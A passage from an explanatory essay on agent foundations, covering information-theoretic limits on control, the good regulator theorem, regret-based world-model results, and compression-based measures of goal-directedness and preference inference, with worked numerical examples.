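where B is the largest fall in entropy that a blind controller with the same actions can produce from any starting distribution. Each bit of observation is therefore worth at most one bit of extra control.

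In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd prove this by sorting the occasions by action. Whenever the controller takes a particular action *a*, it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes *a* would do to a system with starting distribution P(X | a). On those occasions the entropy falls by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives

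H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B.

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | A). Therefore H(X) − H(X′) is at most H(X) − H(X | A) + B, where H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information I(X; A).

The last step of the proof drops the information that the action carries about the final state. Suppose the groom misjudges the gate one time in ten. The gate then ends up open one time in ten and has an entropy of 0.469 bits. If it was equally likely to start open or closed, its entropy has fallen by 0.531 bits, which equals the information his action carries about the initial state. But if the gate starts open 80% of the time, his action carries 0.358 bits about the initial state while the entropy falls by only 0.253. The other 0.105 bits are the information his action carries about the final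 state.

B can be negative. If every available action doubles the range of positions a system might occupy, as can happen in chaotic systems, a blind controller's uncertainty about the position grows by 1 bit at each step. A controller then needs to observe at least 1 bit per step just to keep that uncertainty from growing.

B has to cover every starting distribution, not just the actual one, as an example based on *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, shows. A computer picks one of the 16 five-digit binary strings that end in 1, and a controller types a string. If they match, the display shows 00000. Otherwise it shows one of the other 31 strings at random. A controller that sees the computer's choice always gets 00000, so it removes 4 bits of entropy using 4 bits of information. The best blind controller facing the same 16 strings adds 0.95 bits. The gap is 4.95 bits, which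 is more than the 4 bits observed, so the theorem would fail if B covered only the actual distribution. It holds because B also covers the case of a single known string, which a blind controller could type without adding any entropy, so B is zero.

The theorem distinguishes the groom from a melting ice cube, which Wentworth's equivalence between utility and description length could not do. Ice melts without observing anything, so its melting counts towards B. However, the bound can miss real observation. If the gate has a spring and catch, B is 1 bit, so the bound doesn't show that a groom who looks and pushes has used any information, although he has used a full bit.

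Entropy also doesn't depend on which state the controller brings about. By this measure, a groom who always leaves the gate open does as well as one who always closes it, even if the horses escape.

### Replacing entropy with utility

*Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility as an open problem. Readers who tried to prove one found that the obvious version is true but trivial. Suppose a closed gate is worth 1 unit and an open one is worth nothing. If the gate is equally likely to be open or closed, the groom who looks first raises expected utility by 1/2. But a blind groom who starts with a gate that is certainly open can raise it by 1 by pushing the gate. So B is already larger than any gain the observing groom can achieve.

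The same happens in every such problem. A controller's expected gain is a weighted average of the gains from particular pairs of initial state and action, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A blind controller can always get that largest gain if the system is certain to start in the right state. This doesn't work for entropy, because a system in a known state has no entropy to remove. The two cases differ because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and entropy is not. Wentworth's code lengths don't help, since the expected length under a fixed code is also linear.

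According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to general convex cost functions, so it also works with measures other than entropy.

One can still get a limit on expected utility by making both controllers start from the same distribution. Compare the groom with a second groom who pushes just as often but takes no notice of the gate. The KL divergence between their joint distributions of gate and action is exactly I(X; A). Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two distributions can be for a given divergence, and here it implies that the grooms' expected utilities differ by at most

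R √(½ ln 2 × I(X; A)),

where R is the difference between the best and worst utilities and the information is in bits. The best blind groom does at least as well as the second one. So an advantage of half a unit, when R is 1, requires at least 0.72 bits, and the groom used 1. This is a useful limit, but the exchange is no longer bit for bit, and someone has to supply the utilities.

### The good regulator theorem

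The original good regulator theorem comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

Suppose the groom regulates the temperature of a stable with a window. On three days in ten the weather is mild, and the stable is cool if the window is open and warm if it is shut. On the other seven days the window makes no difference, and the stable is warm on four of them and cool on three.

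| On mild days, the groom | Warm days | Cool days | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens the window half the time | 55% | 45% | 0.993 |
| always opens it | 40% | 60% | 0.971 |
| always shuts it | 70% | 30% | 0.881 |

Mixing the two outcomes on mild days makes entropy higher than necessary, because always choosing the one that is already more common would make the distribution more uneven. The same argument works for any state, so an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes in the same state. If it also has no needless randomness, it always gives the same response in the same state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its response is a function of the system's state.

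Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. Being a function of the state is a very weak requirement, met even by a groom who shuts the window every day or a device that copies its input. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly, so it has nothing to infer.

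He can remove the assumption of perfect knowledge by judging the regulator by expected utility instead of entropy. If the groom has only a barometer, his best response depends only on the probabilities that the reading gives to each kind of weather, so two readings that give the same probabilities have the same best response. This is still a result about behaviour, because the groom could follow a chart from barometer readings to window positions and act just like someone who estimated the weather first.

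### A regulator with a notebook

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator must store information before it is determined how that information will be used. Suppose a spectator watches Archer gallop in the morning and bets in the afternoon, with only a short note to remind her of what she saw. Archer's probability of winning is 0.9 after a fast gallop, 0.6 after a steady one and 0.1 after a slow one. In the afternoon a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays £1 if Archer wins.

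If the price is always £0.50, she should buy after a fast or steady gallop, so her note only has to say "buy" or "don't buy". If the price could be either £0.50 or £0.75, she should buy at the higher price only after a fast gallop, so her note has to distinguish all three cases.

The general theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximize expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator must keep some of the first until it decides.
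- It keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set many different tasks, so that any two different probability distributions over the system's state call for different responses in at least one task.

Under these conditions, two early observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior probabilities. If the probabilities are the same, the best response is the same in every task, so storing the difference between the observations would be useless. When the probabilities differ, some task requires different responses, and a memory that merged the observations would sometimes lead to a mistake. The memory is therefore equivalent to the posterior distribution, which is also the summary in Wentworth's minimal map theorem.

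This theorem applies to the inside of the regulator and explains when a chart from readings to responses isn't enough, at least if storage is costly. It determines which cases the spectator must distinguish but not how she represents them, since her notes could be three colours instead of three numbers. It also takes expected utility and posterior probabilities as given, so it gives no reason to adopt either. And it covers only perfect regulators, so it doesn't apply to the spectator's memory if she writes a slightly careless note that costs her a penny a year.

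### World models from low regret

Newer theorems allow for agents that make mistakes by using regret, meaning how far an agent falls short of the best achievable result. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent with low regret on a wide enough range of goals must contain an approximately accurate model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can observe the current one.

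Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7. A tester lets an agent choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls: the gate opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. An agent that is good at reaching goals will choose the more probable one, so it will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switch when *k* reaches about 70. The tester can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.7, without looking inside the agent. An agent with some regret may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely, so the estimate isn't exact, but longer series of pulls make it more accurate. By repeating the test for every state and action, the tester recovers a whole model of how the environment changes.

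The range of goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also found that an agent that only has to achieve goals one step ahead need not contain such a model. If it only wants the gate open after the next action, it needs to know that using the lever works more often than kicking the gate, but not how often either works.

This is much like de Finetti's way of measuring credences, with goals in place of tickets. The conclusion is stronger than a Dutch book's in one respect, because low regret requires credences close to the actual probabilities, while coherent credences can avoid a sure loss even if they are wildly wrong. The premise is also stronger, since the agent has to succeed in the actual environment. The tester sets the goals, so the agent needs no preferences of its own, but regret can't be measured without goals.

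Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this approach to agents that see only part of their environment and to regret averaged over many tasks. By reducing prediction to a series of yes-or-no bets, it shows that low average regret requires both a predictive model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs, even if the agent acts partly at random and is never optimal. If the tasks come from a mixture of different regimes, the agent also needs lasting variables that track which regime it is in. Regret in these theorems measures how much an agent loses by lacking a certain structure, as lost money does in a money-pump argument.

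Regret theorems don't show where in the agent the model is. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices across many goals, so a table listing the right choice for every goal would also pass their test.

Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues, also in 2025, define an agent's success as keeping things within an acceptable range, without using information or regret. They prove that whenever an agent can do this, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that it updates consistently as it senses more. A belief here can be just a set of possibilities. For example, an observer can take a thermostat's "on" state to mean that the room is at one of the temperatures from which heating would keep it comfortable. The beliefs may be trivial. A groom who leaves a self-closing gate alone needs only the belief that the gate is either open or closed. This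 makes the theorem very general, but it also makes the model partly a matter of interpretation. Virgo and colleagues accept this and treat the observer as an essential part of the theory.

### Seeds that follow a forecast

In evolution, a lineage's long-term growth rate measures its success, so no tester has to choose a measure. In 2010, Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann defined the fitness value of information as the increase in this rate when the lineage's members can respond to a cue.

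Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry. A desert plant can produce seeds suited to wet years or to dry ones, and each seed leaves four offspring in the right kind of year and none in the wrong kind. With no cue, a lineage does best by producing equal numbers of both kinds. Half the seeds fail each year, so the population doubles. If every seed could use a reliable cue to develop for the coming year's weather, the population would quadruple. The cue carries 1 bit and adds one doubling per year. The same arithmetic applies to Kelly's gambler with a private wire.

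| Cue available to the seeds | Doublings per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| One shared sign, always right | 2 | 1 |
| One shared sign, right 90% of the time | 1.531 | 0.531 |
| A separate sign for each seed, each right 90% of the time | 1.848 | 0.848 |

In the third row, the best lineage has 90% of its seeds follow the sign and 10% go against it, because a lineage that always followed the sign would die out the first year the sign was wrong. The gain here equals the mutual information between the sign and the weather. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues showed that the gain from a shared cue can't exceed the mutual information, but it can be smaller. For example, if each seed left two offspring in the wrong kind of year instead of none, a perfect sign would add only 0.415 doublings.

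The value in the last row exceeds the 0.531 bits that any one seed receives. Each seed follows its own sign, so 90% of the seeds are right every year and the lineage never has a disastrous year. Together, the signs carry almost the full bit about the weather, and the lineage benefits from all of them. The limit therefore depends on the information available to the whole lineage.

Unlike Kelly's gambler, the plants need no reason to care about long-term growth, because the lineage with the highest growth rate eventually outnumbers the others. This explains why organisms that use information well are common, but it doesn't show that organisms ought to use information well, and a lineage that dies out has not made a mistake in reasoning.

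In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth places coherence theorems in a wider class he calls selection theorems, which describe the properties of systems produced by a selection process such as evolution or neural network training. He expects selection to favour systems that use resources efficiently, and he regards the coherence theorems as an attempt to describe what such systems have in common.

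### Information that keeps a system going

Wentworth's example in the same interview is the bacterium *E. coli*, which measures the sugar around it as it swims. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps going. If the concentration is falling, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists readily say that the cell models its surroundings and pursues goals, although their equations for it describe only chemical reactions.

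In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert defined semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to keep existing. This definition captures Adele Lopez's idea that a bacterium's sensor is about something only because it helps the cell survive. To find the semantic information, they compare what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled only the correlations between the system and its environment. They measure how well the system survives by how low its entropy stays, since a living cell occupies a narrow range of states and a decaying one spreads over many.

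Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or right of a dish, and the lid is equally likely to be red or blue. One molecule in a cell matches the side with the food and another matches the colour of the lid, so the cell has 2 bits of information about its surroundings. If we scramble the link with the food, the cell goes the wrong way half the time and starves. Scrambling the link with the lid does no harm, so only 1 of the 2 bits is semantic.

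This definition correctly assigns no semantic information to a stone, which keeps its entropy low for a long time whether or not its correlations with its surroundings are scrambled. Low entropy is a less reliable guide to survival in other cases. A cell that died and froze solid would also have low entropy, and only a different measure of survival would avoid counting it as a success. The definition also covers only one goal, survival. Information about which slice is onion isn't semantic, however much the diner cares about it, because it doesn't affect whether she survives, and a bee that dies defending its hive uses information against its own survival.

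### Steering distant parts of the world

Wentworth wanted to prove a theorem with a stronger conclusion. Thomas Kwa described it in 2022 as the goal of Wentworth's sequence of posts *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*. The theorem would imply that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their possible states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise statement and proved it before Wentworth did, or who disproved it and proved a well-motivated weaker version.

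In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth explains what would satisfy the premise, and adds that the system must steer robustly. He defines distance using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows those variables learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. Something is far away from the system if many nested blankets lie between them. A general who wins a battle by sending orders from another country clearly satisfies the premise. Melting ice doesn't, because it narrows down only its own state.

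The conclusion also uses blankets. For Wentworth, a search process is a part of the system that takes in a problem and returns a plan, and affects the rest of the system only through these. It need not try every possible action. The world model is another such part, which takes in observations and returns answers to the search process's queries. One reader gave an intuitive reason to expect both parts. Influences from elsewhere keep disturbing a distant target, so a system can hold the target in place only by predicting those influences, including unfamiliar ones, and finding ways to offset them.

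None of the theorems above would satisfy Wentworth. He gives no credit for standard coherence theorems or the original good regulator theorem, because they show only that a system behaves as if it had a certain structure. He also rules out solutions that assume the system can see the whole state of its environment, an assumption Richens and colleagues make. His repaired regulator theorem does establish internal structure, but that structure is a memory rather than a search process.

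Readers suggested several counterexamples. A virus can make a whole population cough without any model or plan. A programmer could set a computer to break into thousands of others a day later, and the computer would not need to understand what it was doing. Requiring control to be robust excludes some of these cases, since people develop immunity to the virus and repair the flaw that the computer exploits. In other cases, a planner, such as the programmer, exists outside the system. Evolution is harder to classify because it adapts organisms to the world with no obvious place where a model is stored.

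Another objection is that a system may not need to separate modelling from planning. A program could repeatedly generate some possible worlds, check how well each fits the evidence, and adjust its plan slightly in proportion to the fit. It could eventually reach the same plan as a program that first worked out what the world was like, without ever storing an overall view of the world. The commenter who proposed this thought it would take more computation, so a theorem might still hold for efficient systems. That theorem would need a premise about computational efficiency, which Kwa's statement doesn't contain.

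Kwa's bounty was due to shrink to nothing over about twelve months, so it would have run out in 2023. There seems to be no public record of anyone claiming it. In December 2025, researchers working on the problem still regarded the Touchette–Lloyd theorem as one of the few relevant results.

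## Can compression show whether a system has goals, and which ones?

Theorems about control give the number of bits that a system must observe, but not what the system is trying to do, if anything. Shah's objection to inferring goals from behaviour is that some utility function fits whatever a system does, even if it is a creature that lies on the ground twitching. One answer is to attribute goals to a system only when they shorten the description of its behaviour. By this standard the twitching creature has no goals, because its utility function has to list every twitch and so is no shorter than a record of the twitches.

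A commenter gave this answer in 2021, in the same discussion of Dutch books in which Wentworth defended expected utility on other grounds. The commenter accepted that utility theory rules out no behaviour, but pointed out that assuming simple goals and beliefs leads to different predictions from assuming a simple policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose a man walks to the station every morning. His walk fits both a simple policy, "left at the church, right at the bank", and a simple goal, "get to the station". If the road by the bank is closed, the policy predicts that he will stop at the barrier, while the goal predicts that he will find a way round it.

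The empirical claim of utility theory is then that simple utility functions will tend to explain what very capable agents do. The commenter conceded that the usual coherence arguments don't support this claim, and wasn't sure that anyone could rebuild them with simplicity as an assumption. Another participant noted exceptions, such as people who follow moral rules like never lying, which are easy to state in ordinary language but require very complicated utility functions. The commenter agreed that a simple policy describes such people better.

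### A destination or a table of moves

Suppose we want to describe how a route-finder moves on a square grid. We could list its move from every square, which takes 2 bits per square because there are four possible moves. Or we could give a program that finds shortest routes on a map the reader already has, followed by the destination. Suppose the program takes 500 bits.

| Grid | Table of moves | Program and destination |
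|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 128 bits | 506 bits |
| 16 × 16 | 512 bits | 508 bits |
| 100 × 100 | 20,000 bits | 513 bits |

On the largest grid, the goal saves more than 19,000 bits. If the route-finder made mistakes, each would take about 15 bits to record, naming the square and the move actually made there, so the program would remain the shorter description until there were roughly 1,300 mistakes.

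On the smallest grid, the table is the shorter description, although the route-finder is the same. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this as an objection to defining agents by compression, since a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision already has a description too short to compress. It proposes testing whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A very simple policy can pass this test, but a rock fails because it wouldn't adapt.

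### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the clerk's comparison into a statistical test. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can treat anything as having beliefs and desires, but that doing so helps us predict some things more than others. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. A neural network that plays Go is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description of what it does.

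In their terms, a device is a function that gives probabilities for the next output from past inputs and outputs. An agent has a utility function *u* and a policy π_u that pursues it with occasional errors. Each kind of explanation forms a mixture, weighted by prior plausibility:

M_device(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x), and M_agent(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x),

where *x* is the series of inputs and *y* the series of outputs. If both kinds are equally likely at first, Bayes's rule gives

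P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

The negative base-2 logarithm of each mixture is a code length in bits, so the odds that the system is an agent double for every bit by which including goals shortens the code.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and the cell in front. Their agents head for one of the balloons and take a best move with probability 1 − ε, where ε is unknown. These are their results, converted to bits:

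| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Made 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The direct route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route favours one even more strongly, because the balloon is hard to reach by reacting to nearby cells. Random moves take 200 bits to describe without any theory, and neither explanation shortens the description, but the test still gives devices a probability of 92%. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a fixed goal, the agent description was longer than the device description (132.9 bits against 93.0), but it fell to 43.7 bits when agents could occasionally change goals.

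The test compares only the explanations on its two lists. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the test could not have classified the triangle that turned at walls as an agent with that goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on an observer's prior knowledge.

### Goals against chance

A second measure does without a list of devices and compares a goal with pure chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. For every level of success the mouse could have, there is a most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision this policy has the same exponential form as the choices of Ortega and Braun's limited agents:

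π_β(d | s) = exp(β EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β EU(d′, s)),

where *s* is the situation, *d* the decision and β the degree of competence. The score of a policy π is the number of bits by which the best-fitting β predicts it better than chance:

score = max over β of E_π[log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂ (1/n)],

with *n* the number of available moves. For this mouse the best β predicts the cheese with probability 0.8. That gives an average code length of 0.722 bits instead of 1, so the score is 0.278. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero.

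Multiplying all the utilities by ten changes the savings in Wentworth's code for utilities but not this score, because the observer fits β to the behaviour. The score is zero for any utility function whose value the system's decisions can't affect.

If the goal is unknown, the observer picks some target variables, such as the mouse's final position, and takes the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. MacDermott and colleagues tested the known-goal and unknown-goal scores on a windy 4 × 10 grid with a cliff. As they made a policy more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, using the best policy for each goal size. The known-goal score fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The unknown-goal score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares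 and so looked as if it were pursuing only those. The utility function that best compresses a behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one that produced it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how to tell wanting the cheese from wanting to eat it now, or wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. Such goals predict different behaviour in some situations, but an observer who never sees those situations will score them equally. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a mouse in a grid with no cheese is as goal-directed towards cheese as it could be, whatever it does. This is less troubling, since the mouse's score is zero. They add that two mice competing for the same cheese must each predict the other, which quickly makes the calculation intractable. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits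 a system, not an objective property of the system.

### A goal wrapped around a policy

Both measures limit which goals count. They have to, because adding a few lines to any program for a policy turns it into a utility function like the twitching creature's, which assigns 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to anything else. For example, the diner who swaps toppings in a circle follows a three-line table, and the utility function that rewards her swaps is the same table with a 1 beside each line.

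Goal-directed systems can also be described as devices. If a device can be any program, the 500-bit route-finding program is itself a device, because it turns inputs into outputs. Orseau and colleagues note that under Solomonoff's prior, which gives short programs more weight, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter for agents. So if neither goals nor devices are restricted, the two kinds of description take almost the same number of bits for every behaviour. The goal description saved bits in the route-finder example because devices were limited to tables.

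Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for running time as well as length, so a device that imitates a planner incurs a large penalty. But their agents incur no penalty for planning, so everything might now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose squaring the prior weight of each utility function, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. Either explanation can then come out as more probable, but the choice of exponent influences which one does.

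MacDermott and colleagues instead leave the system's own actions out of the target variables. Including those actions gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score, so the researchers see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The observer must then choose the variables and may miss the one that matters.

The result also depends on the description language. In a language with a five-bit command for finding shortest routes, the destination takes 7 bits to describe and the table takes 8, even on a grid of four squares. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing languages to a constant, but the difference in length between the goal and device descriptions is also a constant, so changing languages can change which is shorter.

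Work from 2025 mostly accepts this relativity. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can explain any input-output system as pursuing some goal; a rock, for example, may have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which goals are meaningful, and whether a system counts as an agent depends on that decision. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) considers only a system's external behaviour and suggests that there will generally be many ways to interpret the system as an agent.

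### Separating goals from errors

Suppose the man on his way to the station turns into a dead end every morning, passes a bakery and comes back. Perhaps he wants to reach the station and keeps making the same mistake, or he likes the smell of bread and is making no mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that favoring simpler explanations can't settle such questions.

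They divide a policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the man wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all his skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with his behaviour if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

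- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

The man wants nothing according to the first pair, is perfectly rational according to the second, and is perfectly perverse according to the third.

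The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program. Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair. Running *p* on R produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a small addition. Another small addition turns π into any of the three pairs above. If the additions come to at most *c* bits,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

No compatible pair, including the true one, can be more than *c* bits simpler than these three. The same method also gives a pair with the opposite goals. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative, then (−p, −R) also produces π and is about as simple as (p, R). So the explanation that the man wants to reach the station is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to avoid it and plans against his own goal.

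More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation. Penalizing running time doesn't help either, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code, because it can then recognize a wrapped policy and run it directly. Not knowing the man's reward function matters in practice, because whatever a helper does for him, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function he might have.

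Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would mislead. Their evidence is that such an account would have to record details such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine, and that people disagree about which choices are mistakes, as they do over the Allais gambles. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for a route-finder, whose sensible description is short. Even for a route-finder, though, preferring simplicity produces at best a near tie between the sensible account and the degenerate ones.

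One critic objected online that a similar argument would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions. If so, the theorem applies to splitting descriptions into two parts in general. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use any split that predicts correctly, whereas someone who wants to help the man has to know which part contains his wishes.

Separating a system's goals from its errors takes an assumption beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because nobody can learn it from observation alone. Both formal measures make such an assumption by treating errors as random, so an observer who considers that someone might like bakeries will read the same detour every morning as a wish. This assumption still can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one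 that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that agents usually get more of what they want than they would by chance.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and if the agent behaves optimally in all of them. The theorem applies where the agent does not always behave optimally.

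Looking inside the agent may help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, and Bob is betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging it by his confidence. For this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart from her algorithm if one part calculated the odds from the cards and another read Bob's manner, but the observer would have to know what each part represents. The 2026 work on language models partly does this by evaluating an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the true state of its environment. A walker with an outdated map may then count as trying to reach the station even while he walks away from it.

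### Scoring the circular diner

Suppose that in every round a diner must swap her slice for one of the two toppings she doesn't have, and that she starts equally often with each topping. If she ranks onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom, a utility function over toppings predicts every swap, and she scores 1 bit per swap. The circular diner swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. How well a utility function predicts these swaps depends on three differences,

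u(pineapple) − u(onion), u(onion) − u(mushroom) and u(mushroom) − u(pineapple),

which add up to zero. A function that predicts one of her swaps better than chance must predict another worse, and the average never beats a coin toss. She scores zero.

The score therefore detects the fault that the pizza pump exploits, without needing a cook or any pennies. But it doesn't give the diner a reason to change. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin also scores zero, and the missing bit matters only to an observer who insists on describing the diner by a goal. The clerk can predict all the diner's swaps from the three-line table. A dominance condition requires an alternative that would have been better for the diner, and the calculation doesn't refer to one. A high score doesn't mean that an agent does well either, as the mouse that runs from the cheese shows.

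Measures of this kind can't replace the dominance condition, but they could provide evidence it needs about what the diner wants. The money pump assumes that she wants to keep her pennies and isn't paying for the pleasure of swapping. If she takes the cheaper of two identical slices whenever she has the choice, a goal of saving money predicts those purchases well. If we also assume that the purchases aren't mistakes, the penny she pays to end up with the slice she started with is a loss by her own standards.
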